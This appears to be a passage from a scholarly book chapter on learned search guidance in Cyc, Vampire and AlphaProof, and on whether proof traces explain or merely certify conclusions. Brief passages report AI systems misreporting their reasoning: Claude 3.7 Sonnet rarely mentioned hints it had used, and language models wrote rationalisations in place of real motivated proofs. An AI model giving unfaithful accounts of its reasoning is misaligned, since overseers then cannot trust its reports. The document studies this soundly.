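Cycorp tried learned search guidance in 2007, when Taylor and colleagues trained small neural networks to replace Cyc's Tactician. They used a process modelled on evolution, starting with 100 candidates, each made up of five networks, one for each type of tactic. A network used Cyc's estimates of a tactic's productivity and of how completely it would answer the query to give the tactic a score between 0 and 1. Cyc then ranked the available tactics by score. After each round, the program discarded weak candidates and made new ones by combining and altering the best.

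Taylor and colleagues trained the candidates on 382 queries and tested them on 381 others. After 14 rounds, the best candidate from each of three trials scored better than the hand-tuned Tactician on the test queries. When they built a learned Tactician into Cyc's engine, the median time to a first answer fell by about half, but the mean rose by about 30% because a few long queries took even longer.

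Most of the improvement came from queries for which the learned Tactician picked a method that produces its first results quickly, while the old one picked a method that produces the full set slightly sooner. This is expected, because training rewarded a fast first answer. Of 1,648 queries, the old Tactician answered 13 that the new one missed, and the new one answered 9 that the old one missed. Both used the same knowledge base, so search control determined whether the user got an answer to these 22 queries.

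The experiment excluded transformation, so it did not cover the use of rules such as the one about Homer and doughnuts. *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) addresses that part of the search. Cyc had 21.7 million assertions by then, and a rule written for one subject could match a question about another. For instance, a query about the events that make up a birthday party could lead Cyc to a rule about the absorption of photons.

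The first remedy was to learn where each rule works. One rule is, roughly, that an object found in a place is also found in the larger place that contains it. A program collected 1,900 successful uses of this rule, such as inferring that the University of Minnesota is in Minnesota because it is in Minneapolis. From these it built a decision tree, which tests the types of things involved. This tree requires the larger place to be a geographical region. If someone asks what is inside a particular leaf cell, Cyc can still use the rule, but it tries the rule late because a cell is not a geographical region. The experiments used 18,383 such trees.

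The second remedy was to predict how many answers a subproblem would yield. Sharma and colleagues ran stored queries, sampled 40% of the resulting subproblems and recorded 46 properties of each, which gave 2.5 million data points. One property was the number of literals. Subproblems with a single literal succeeded 94% of the time and those with two literals only 0.9% of the time. A linear regression on ten of the properties did about as well as one that used them all. Cyc then added the two learned scores to those from its older heuristics:

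score = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × (decision-tree score) + *w*₂ × (predicted answers)

Here *w*₀ is the combined score from the older heuristics, and Cyc works next on the subproblem with the highest total. With a limit of five minutes per query, the results were:

| Test queries | Number | Answered before | Answered after | Total time before | Total time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% | 13.7 hours | 0.8 hours |
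| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% | 55.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% | 100.8 hours | 6.8 hours |

The older heuristics were a fairly strong baseline, since Cyc's developers had worked on them for 31 years. They still left more than half the queries unanswered, and the new ordering answered about 1,850 more from the same facts and rules. The gain may not be the same size in everyday use. Sharma and colleagues deliberately chose hard queries, and they do not say whether they kept the training queries out of the test sets.

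A Cyc justification for the University of Minnesota's location would list the rule and the facts about Minneapolis, but not the scores. The decision tree could support a readable explanation of the search, for example that Cyc postponed the rule because a cell is not a geographical region. The regression is harder to explain because it gives weight to properties such as the ratio of positive to negative literals, which might predict success well without giving a user a reason to prefer one line of reasoning to another.

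### A neural network in Vampire

Some general provers now use machine learning to choose clauses. *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (2017) added a neural network to E's mix of clause-selection rules, and E proved more statements within the same time and memory. In *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, Suda (2025) replaced Vampire's selection by size and age with a single queue ordered by a neural network's scores.

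When Vampire starts, one part of the network processes the whole problem as a graph and represents each symbol and starting clause as a list of numbers. It ignores the names of symbols, because *f* may mean addition in one problem and "mother of" in the next. During the search, a second part describes each new clause based on its symbols, and a third describes it based on its history, meaning the parent clauses and inference rules that produced it. Suda regards these two descriptions as generalisations of clause size and age.

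A final part turns the descriptions into a score. In Suda's main experiments, it received 32 numbers for the clause's form (**w**), 32 for its history (**a**) and 12 simple measurements (**s**), which included ordinary size and age:

**h** = max(0, **M**[**w**, **a**, **s**] + **b**)
score = **v** · **h**

The first line combines the 76 inputs into 256 new numbers and replaces any negative ones with zero. The second line takes a weighted sum of the results. Training sets the values of **M**, **b** and **v**. Vampire scores each clause once and always picks the waiting clause with the highest score.

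The training data come from successful runs. At each pick, the program compares the waiting clauses that later appeared in the proof with the rest, and adjusts the network to score the proof clauses higher. Line 160 of the 15-line proof about groups would count as a good choice for as long as it was waiting, while a clause that could have led to a different proof would count as a bad one. The network therefore learns which clauses tend to end up in proofs, but no one supplies a reason for trying them.

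On problems not seen in training, the guided prover solved 20% more than Vampire's default strategy in about ten seconds each. Suda's basic version needed on average 5.5 times fewer picks than the default strategy on problems that both could solve, but it needed more in 7.2% of cases. Running the network took about a third of the computation. With a longer time limit, the guided prover also solved 130 problems that no system had solved in the latest round of ratings, including 49 that no system had ever been recorded as solving.

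Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, repeated the training on four collections. TPTP is the standard library of test problems for provers. The others come from Mizar, Isabelle and Coq, three systems in which people write proofs for a computer to check. Each network in this table learned from the collection on which it was then tested:

| Collection | Problems | Solved by default | Solved with network | Gain |
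|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (training problems) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| Coq | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

Chvalovský and colleagues found that a network usually did worse than no network on a collection it had not been trained on. The one apparent exception was the TPTP network, which helped on the Mizar problems, but this advantage disappeared when they removed the Mizar problems that TPTP contains. They conclude that the networks mostly exploit the way problems are written in each collection, rather than general principles of proof. Training on all four collections at once took 17 days and produced a network that performed nearly as well as each specialised one.

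Chvalovský and colleagues also tried to find out why a network fails on unfamiliar problems. On one TPTP problem, Vampire found a proof after about 160 picks when guided by the network trained on TPTP. They then rescored the same waiting clauses with the network trained on Coq problems, without letting it affect the search. One clause fell from the top of the queue to about 8,000th place. They could see every score and rank but reported no single dominant explanation for such differences. A complete log of this prover's search control would show that Vampire picked one clause before another because its score was higher, but even the prover's developers might be unable to explain the score.

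Neural guidance doesn't change the form of a Vampire proof, because the network's scores are not premises of any line. A proof found with the network can therefore go through the same checks as any other. Bodingbauer and colleagues convert each inference in a finished proof into a small theorem for Lean. They tested proofs that Vampire found without neural guidance. Lean confirmed 98% of 3,860 proofs for problems already in clause form and 85% of 3,897 proofs for problems in ordinary logical notation. The rest timed out or produced errors in Lean, partly because the conversion does not yet support all of Vampire's roughly 200 inference rules.

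### Proposals that a checker accepts

In Vampire, the network only ranks steps that the inference rules have already produced, but in other systems a neural model proposes the step itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, described in *Nature* in 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. The engine first deduces everything it can from the diagram. If this doesn't produce a proof, the model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine runs again.

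A simple case is proving that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal in an isosceles triangle with *AB* = *AC*. The model generates *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. The triangles *ABD* and *ACD* have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. Anyone can check this proof, but it doesn't record why the model generated the midpoint or which other points it generated first. A teacher would probably explain that the line *AD* splits the triangle into mirror images, which is a good reason to draw *D*, but the system didn't record that reason.

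AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, works in Lean. A neural network proposes the next command in a proof, Lean runs it and returns what remains to be proved, and a search program selects which attempts to continue. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean. The finished proof contains the commands that worked. The design is attractive because Lean checks proofs independently of the network, so the result is sound even if most of the network's proposals are wrong.

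The same arrangement now produces mathematics in bulk. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can rely on the checker for the steps but still has to check that the formal statement matches the original claim. A mathematician who wants to reuse the method on another problem would also want to know what suggested the key steps, which a Lean proof need not include.

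### Same problem, different guidance

Vampire applies the same inference rules whichever clause the network ranks first, so guidance cannot make it accept an invalid step. Guidance can affect which proof Vampire finds and whether it finds one in time. Chvalovský and colleagues illustrate both effects with two versions of a problem from Mizar. One version contains only the facts that a human proof needed. Vampire solved it with both the TPTP network and the Mizar network, but the two proofs were different. The other version adds many earlier results, most of them irrelevant. Vampire solved it with the TPTP network but failed with the Mizar network. This may be because the Mizar network was trained only on problems without irrelevant facts.

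Suda added a little random noise to the scores and found that repeated runs solved additional problems. A user who repeats a failed query might therefore get an answer even though the facts, rules and network are the same.

A missed proof could do more harm in Cyc, where default conclusions depend on finding no exception. A learned score that ranked the rule for an exception very low could change the answer. Neither Cyc study reports whether the two versions ever gave different answers to the same query, so it is unclear how often this happens.

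Learned guidance makes less difference when the user can wait and the prover has many strategies to try. Chvalovský and colleagues spent 20 days looking for good strategies, or combinations of settings, for Vampire, once with networks and once without. Within about ten seconds, a schedule drawn from both sets of strategies would solve 76.1% of the TPTP problems, compared with 67.8% for a schedule without networks. Over the whole 20 days, the search with networks solved 13,195 problems and the search without them solved 12,720, including 52 that the first did not solve.

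## Whether a trace explains a conclusion or certifies it

The neural network in Vampire affects which proof the prover finds, but it appears nowhere in that proof. The proof is a complete explanation if a valid argument from accepted premises is enough, but not if an explanation has to include what produced the answer. Many mathematicians would find both standards insufficient, because they also want a proof to make clear why the theorem is true, or how anyone could have thought of it.

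### A valid argument as the explanation

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic reason for disregarding how someone found an argument. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he separated the context of discovery from the context of justification, and illustrated this with the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it in public. Reichenbach left discovery to psychology and held that the theory of knowledge should examine a logical substitute for the actual thinking, in which each step is properly supported.

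A proof trace is a substitute of this kind. The library program's failed attempts with R1 and R4 are part of the discovery that Mara may enter the archive, while the five printed lines are the justification. On this view, a trace can omit the failures for the same reason that a mathematics paper can omit the author's discarded attempts.

Lenat and Marcus propose sixteen requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which mostly fits this view. A user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should reach more and more fundamental knowledge, ending in first principles and accepted facts, and each item should have a known source. They observe that people seldom hold one another to this standard, except in science and in very important decisions, such as those about a family's healthcare. The follow-up questions are all about the grounds for a premise, rather than how the system searched for the argument.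 Lenat and Marcus do say that the system should "recount" its reasoning, which suggests a record of what it did, but a system could meet the detailed conditions they give with an argument it had built afterwards.

Reichenbach's distinction works well when search control cannot change the answer. Without limits, the program admits Mara whatever the order of the rules, so a guard at the archive door needs only the proof. The proof does not explain why the program relied on her contract instead of her escort. A defender of the distinction can reply that this question is about the program, not Mara. That is a good reply for the guard, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to make the program faster.

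A limit on the search makes it harder to explain a conclusion without also explaining how the program searched. Suppose the program tries R3 first and may make only four rule attempts. Mara is admitted on the first attempt because a curator escorts her. Ines has a signed contract but no escort, so the program tries R3, R1, R2 and R4, stops, and reports "not proved". With two more attempts, R5 and R6 would have admitted her. Mara's trace is a sound argument, but it would mislead anyone using it to find out why she got in and Ines did not. They would naturally conclude that Ines needs an escort, although the library's rules admit her without one.

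Fred's case is worse because Cyc might withdraw the answer itself if it searched further. A proof that relies only on facts and valid steps stays valid whatever the search skipped, but the argument that Fred speaks Spanish at home holds only if there is no better argument against it. The extent of the search is therefore part of the justification, and Reichenbach's distinction is no reason to leave it out.

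### A record of what produced the answer

A proof trace that omits search control may lack what research on neural networks calls faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the faithfulness of an explanation as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case if the judge believes that it reports the model's reasoning.

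Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language-processing models, but their warnings also apply to Cyc. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, even for a system designed to be transparent. They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would be judging how plausible it is. For example, the chain of places from Austin to the Milky Way reads the same whether Cyc recorded it during reasoning or reconstructed it afterwards.

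Explanations can also help users perform better without reflecting how the system reached its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlighting which outputs to trust, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with the system's reasoning.

Faithfulness is difficult to test, and some existing tests do not suit symbolic programs. Jacovi and Goldberg found that such tests can assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method would then be unfaithful if it gave different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. This assumption is wrong for the library program. Without limits, the program gives the same answers with R1 first or R3 first but prints different proofs for Mara,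 and each proof correctly lists steps that the program took.

Another test deletes the parts of the input that the explanation presents as important, to see whether the answer changes, or keeps only those parts, to see whether it stays the same. Mara's trace passes when the program keeps only the facts and rules in the five lines, but fails when someone deletes her contract, because she can still enter with her escort. The Spanish argument about Fred would pass both versions of the test. Cyc still answers "Spanish" if it keeps only the argument's premises, and has no support for that answer without them. The trace would look faithful even though the time limit decided the answer, and someone would have to vary the limit to detect this.

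Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because any explanation simplifies. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input. This approach seems well suited to Cyc's justifications. A justification might closely reflect how Cyc answered a query that matched stored facts, but only loosely reflect how it handled one that relied on a precomputed table and ran out of time.

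Later work has refined the definition. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), the same two researchers called the demand for faithfulness vague and incomplete, because readers draw conclusions from an explanation that go beyond what it reports. A reader who sees only the Spanish argument may wrongly assume that Cyc looked for rivals and rejected them, even though each line is accurate. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, objected that many tests only compare a model's outputs with one another, and so measure consistency instead of faithfulness to the internal process. Developers of symbolic systems can test faithfulness more directly by logging what the engine does and comparing the log with the explanation.

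The reasoning that a language model writes out before an answer may be neither a valid argument nor an accurate record of how the model reached that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. A proof trace may be just as poor a record, but a reader can check whether its argument is valid.

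### Proofs that show that a theorem holds but not why

A faithful record can also fail to explain the conclusion. A full log of the scores that Vampire's network gave each clause would be faithful, but a reader would not learn from it why a group is commutative.

Mathematicians made this complaint about computer proofs long before neural guidance. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map, and its 1976 proof relied on a computer to check many cases. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who answered "Not really" when asked whether the computer had settled the question, and said, "A mathematical proof should not only be correct, but insightful."

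A small example from the philosopher Marc Lange makes the complaint precise. On a calculator, the digits 1 to 9 form a square. If you type the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in order and then in reverse, the resulting number is divisible by 37. The left-hand column, for instance, gives 147,741.

There are eight lines and two directions, so a program can prove the claim by doing sixteen divisions. Its trace would be valid, and it would also be faithful, because the program did exactly those divisions. Yet it leaves the result looking like a coincidence. A different proof starts from the fact that the digits on any line are evenly spaced, so that they can be written as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The six-digit number is then:

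100,000*a* + 10,000(*a* + *d*) + 1,000(*a* + 2*d*) + 100(*a* + 2*d*) + 10(*a* + *d*) + *a*
= 111,111*a* + 12,210*d*
= 37 × (3,003*a* + 330*d*)

Mark Steiner, in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises something in the theorem. The proof fails for an object without the property, and varying the property yields related theorems. Even spacing fits this description. The digits 1, 2 and 5 are not evenly spaced, and 125,521 is not divisible by 37. The digits 0, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced, though they do not lie on a line of the keypad, and 048,840 is 37 × 1,320.

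Lange, in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), puts more weight on what people find striking about a result. The striking feature here is that the claim holds for every line, so a proof explains it only if it uses something all the lines share. If nothing about a theorem stood out, there might be no "why" question to answer. On either account, the sixteen divisions certify the result without explaining it.

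However, neither account requires an explanatory proof to include search control. The algebra explains the divisibility whether a person found it in a minute or a program found it after a million failed attempts. Some of what people find lacking in machine proofs is therefore a better argument, which a log of the search would not supply.

The gap between certifying a conclusion and explaining it can now be very large. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group whose members helped build the project's platform, reports that Claude produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and fills 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathematicians who want to understand why the theorem is true can still read Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, and use the Lean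 proof to be certain that it is true.

For a new theorem, there might be no such second source. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) imagines a 10,000-page Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. Every step in the imagined proof is correct, but none of its ideas can be reused. Such a proof would be enough if mathematics aimed only to establish which statements are true.

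### Motivated proofs

A proof can explain its theorem without showing how anyone thought of the proof. The mathematician George Pólya discussed this in "With, or Without, Motivation?" (1949), using a proof of an inequality that begins by introducing a sequence of numbers without explanation. Rebecca Morris, in an American Mathematical Society abstract (AMS 2015), credits him with two demands, that readers can recognise each step as correct and that they can see how it advances the argument. She adds that they should also be able to see where each step comes from. *Motivated Proofs* (Morris 2019) treats being motivated as a quality separate from explanatory power.

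Motivation is closer to search control than Steiner's and Lange's kind of explanation is. In *Rationality in Mathematical Proofs*, Hamami and Morris (2023) quote Henri Poincaré's remark that the order of the steps in a proof matters much more than the steps themselves, and Saunders Mac Lane's that each step is there for some definite reason. A trace records the order of its steps, but usually not the reasons for that order.

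Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, give an example from algebra. In some number systems, a power of a nonzero number *x* can be zero. If 8 counts as 0, as it does when one keeps only remainders after division by 8, then 2³ = 0. The theorem is that if some power of *x* is zero, 1 + *x* has an inverse, a number that gives 1 when multiplied by it. For the case *x*³ = 0, the usual proof has two lines:

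Let *y* = 1 − *x* + *x*².
Then (1 + *x*)*y* = 1 + *x*³ = 1.

The proof is correct, but the reader has to accept *y* as a gift. The motivated version treats the inverse as an unknown. The only materials available are 1 and *x*, so it tries the general form *a* + *bx* + *cx*² and multiplies out:

(1 + *x*)(*a* + *bx* + *cx*²) = *a* + (*a* + *b*)*x* + (*b* + *c*)*x*² + *cx*³

The product has to equal 1, so *a* = 1, *a* + *b* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0, which gives *b* = −1 and *c* = 1. The last term is zero because *x*³ = 0. For *x* = 2, the inverse of 3 is 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, and 3 × 3 = 9, which leaves remainder 1.

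The longer version would teach a student a method for other problems and show exactly where the assumption about *x*³ comes in, but it would add nothing for a proof checker. Published proofs tend to look like the shorter version. Frieder and colleagues attribute this partly to journal page limits, and *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes that the literature favours successful proofs over the often rich processes that led to them.

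Motivation is easy to fake, however. When Frieder and colleagues asked two 2024 language models, o1-preview and Llama 3.2, for motivated proofs of five results, the models often put an empty justification before the unexplained step. One of Llama's attempts contained the contradiction that an element both did and did not belong to a certain set, then continued with the standard construction anyway. Frieder and colleagues suspect that the result was in Llama's training data and that the justification was a rationalisation.

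Timothy Gowers, who co-wrote the paper, is trying to make the idea strict enough to rule such things out. His aim, described in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022), is a finite set of move types that can generate every proof a person would judge motivated. He calls an expression a rabbit out of a hat if it is in no sense present in the current state of the problem, as with 1 − *x* + *x*² above.

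Gowers's *Creating a database of motivated proofs* announced a public collection of such proofs in September 2025, with a target of around 1,000 entries within two years. Contributors will use an interface that does not let them type in formulas. They can select expressions already on the screen, choose from short menus and accept obvious suggestions. To find an object with some property, they can put in a placeholder and collect the conditions it has to meet, as with *a*, *b* and *c*.

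Gowers counts a known theorem as an obvious suggestion if it is among ChatGPT's first suggestions in response to a fair prompt. This rule of thumb is convenient, but it will let through more surprising ideas as models improve. Gowers foresaw this problem and plans to have moderators. By March 2026, the group had a working prototype, built mainly by Anand Tadipatri, which Gowers called very preliminary (Gowers, 2026, *Towards a database of motivated proofs*).

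Gowers also hoped that the database would help AI, because he expected models trained on conventional proofs to struggle with research-level problems. Progress since then, including the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, makes that expectation look too pessimistic, but the database's benefit to human readers does not depend on it.

The project does not ask contributors how they found their proofs. Gowers points out that people can forget where an idea came from within seconds, and that in describing their discoveries they may say too much about themselves and too little about what made the proof possible to find. A structured motivated proof is a route that someone could reasonably have taken. Like a rebuilt explanation in Cyc, it may be excellent for teaching without describing how the result was actually found.

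### Proof plans

A program can both explain a conclusion and certify it if the plan that guides its search is stored in a readable form. Alan Bundy, at the University of Edinburgh, proposed this in "The Use of Explicit Plans to Guide Inductive Proofs" (1988). In his approach, a tactic is a small program that carries out part of a proof. A method specifies when a tactic applies and what it should achieve. A planner links methods into a plan for the whole theorem, and the tactics then construct the formal proof.

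Take the claim that (*x* + *y*) + *z* = *x* + (*y* + *z*) for whole numbers. A proof by induction assumes the claim for *x* and derives it for the next number, *s*(*x*). It can use the rule *s*(*a*) + *b* = *s*(*a* + *b*):

(*s*(*x*) + *y*) + *z* = *s*(*x*) + (*y* + *z*)
*s*(*x* + *y*) + *z* = *s*(*x*) + (*y* + *z*)
*s*((*x* + *y*) + *z*) = *s*(*x*) + (*y* + *z*)
*s*((*x* + *y*) + *z*) = *s*(*x* + (*y* + *z*))

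The two expressions inside *s* are now the two sides of the assumption, so they are equal and the proof is finished. An ordinary trace records the same rule three times. Bundy's plan also includes the reason for choosing that rule, a strategy called rippling. The extra *s* marks where the goal differs from the assumption, so the program uses only rules that move the *s* outwards, until the expressions inside it match the assumption.

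This explanation is faithful as well as helpful, because rippling restricted the search, just as NEOMYCIN's metarules directed its consultations. Bundy's group later added "critics", which made it possible to give a readable account of a failed attempt too. A critic examines the condition that stopped a method from applying and suggests a repair, such as a missing lemma.

People can rarely supply such a record of their own reasoning. *Plans and planning in mathematical proofs*, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, looks for plans in the agents who produced a proof rather than in the proof itself. Bundy's planner is such an agent, and its plans can be inspected. But someone first had to recognise rippling as a strategy and write it down. When several methods apply, something also has to determine which one the planner tries first, and the plan need not record the reason for that choice. A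 network that learned to prefer certain clauses has no comparable description to store.

### Clancey's second thoughts

A stored strategy or rule still needs its own justification. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) treated a justification as a design rationale, which should cite what was wrong with the previous version of the model in use. This replaced the view he had taken in his work on MYCIN, that the support for a rule objectively documents why the rule is correct. He argued that any number of rationalisations for or against a rule are possible, and that they depend on changing circumstances.

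The textbook support for the rule about steroids is that they weaken the immune response, which makes the rule credible. A design rationale might instead record that an earlier version of the program had missed infections in patients on steroids. That would also support the rule, and a later developer would learn from it what to test before changing the rule. Cyc's record of an assertion's author and date is useful, but it doesn't include the problem that the assertion was meant to fix.

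Clancey also found that the same sequence of questions from a student could fit different strategies, depending on what one assumed the student knew about medicine. This makes it hard to infer reasons from a log, because a complete list of the steps a program took may be consistent with several plans, including plans the program did not follow.

His argument is about the reasons for having a rule, not the record of its use. When MYCIN reported that the steroids rule had failed because the patient was not taking steroids, that was what had happened in the run.

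### Writing control as further premises

Those who think a valid argument is enough to explain a conclusion have a good reply to the cases of Fred and Ines. If part of the search control affects the answer, one can add it as a premise. The trace then includes it, and the argument is again the whole explanation.

Search control can become a premise when it stands in for a claim about the subject. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism tested the patient's age first to avoid asking whether a child was an alcoholic. Clancey compares this ordering with an explicit statement that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic. He wonders in what sense the statement is more explicit, given that MYCIN did not understand alcoholism. The statement clearly helps human readers, though, because a physician can dispute it but would hardly notice the order of two conditions. A preference for expert sources over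 novices can be made a premise in the same way.

It can also work for negation as failure. Keith Clark showed in 1978 that, for a wide class of rule sets, one can replace each "if" with "if and only if" and then turn a completed, failed search into a proof of the negation. The library's first three rules become one premise: a person may enter if and only if that person is a curator, holds a pass while the archive is open, or has a curator as an escort. Suppose the library has no facts about a man named Leo, and its lists are complete. The proof is then:

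1. Leo is not a curator, and no curator escorts him.
2. Leo has no signed contract, so he is not on the staff.
3. Leo is not a visiting scholar either, so he holds no pass.
4. Therefore, Leo may not enter.

The dead ends that an ordinary trace omits are now lines of the proof. This method works only if the search has finished. In Ines's case, the program stopped before resolving the route through her contract, so it has no proof that she isn't allowed to enter, and under the library's rules no such proof exists.

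A time limit is harder to handle this way. Fred's trace could include the premise that the engine searched for a quarter of a second and found no other argument. That premise would be true and worth printing, but it wouldn't make it more likely that Fred speaks Spanish. It would instead support the conclusion that the best argument found in that time favours Spanish.

A program's control also can't all be written as rules. In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles adds a premise stating that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts that too but still refuses the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on without end. Similarly, a program that stores "look for exceptions first" as a rule needs something to make it consult that rule before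 the others. Another rule can do that, but eventually the program needs code that applies a rule without consulting another one first.

Stating control explicitly has drawbacks even where it is possible. One of NEOMYCIN's metarules was to ask general questions before specific ones. Clancey considered replacing it with the conditions that make this sensible, for example that the user is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program would then need data on how common each finding is and whether the current user is in a hurry, and it would have to check both. It would also stop asking general questions in situations where they might have helped but which nobody had thought to list.
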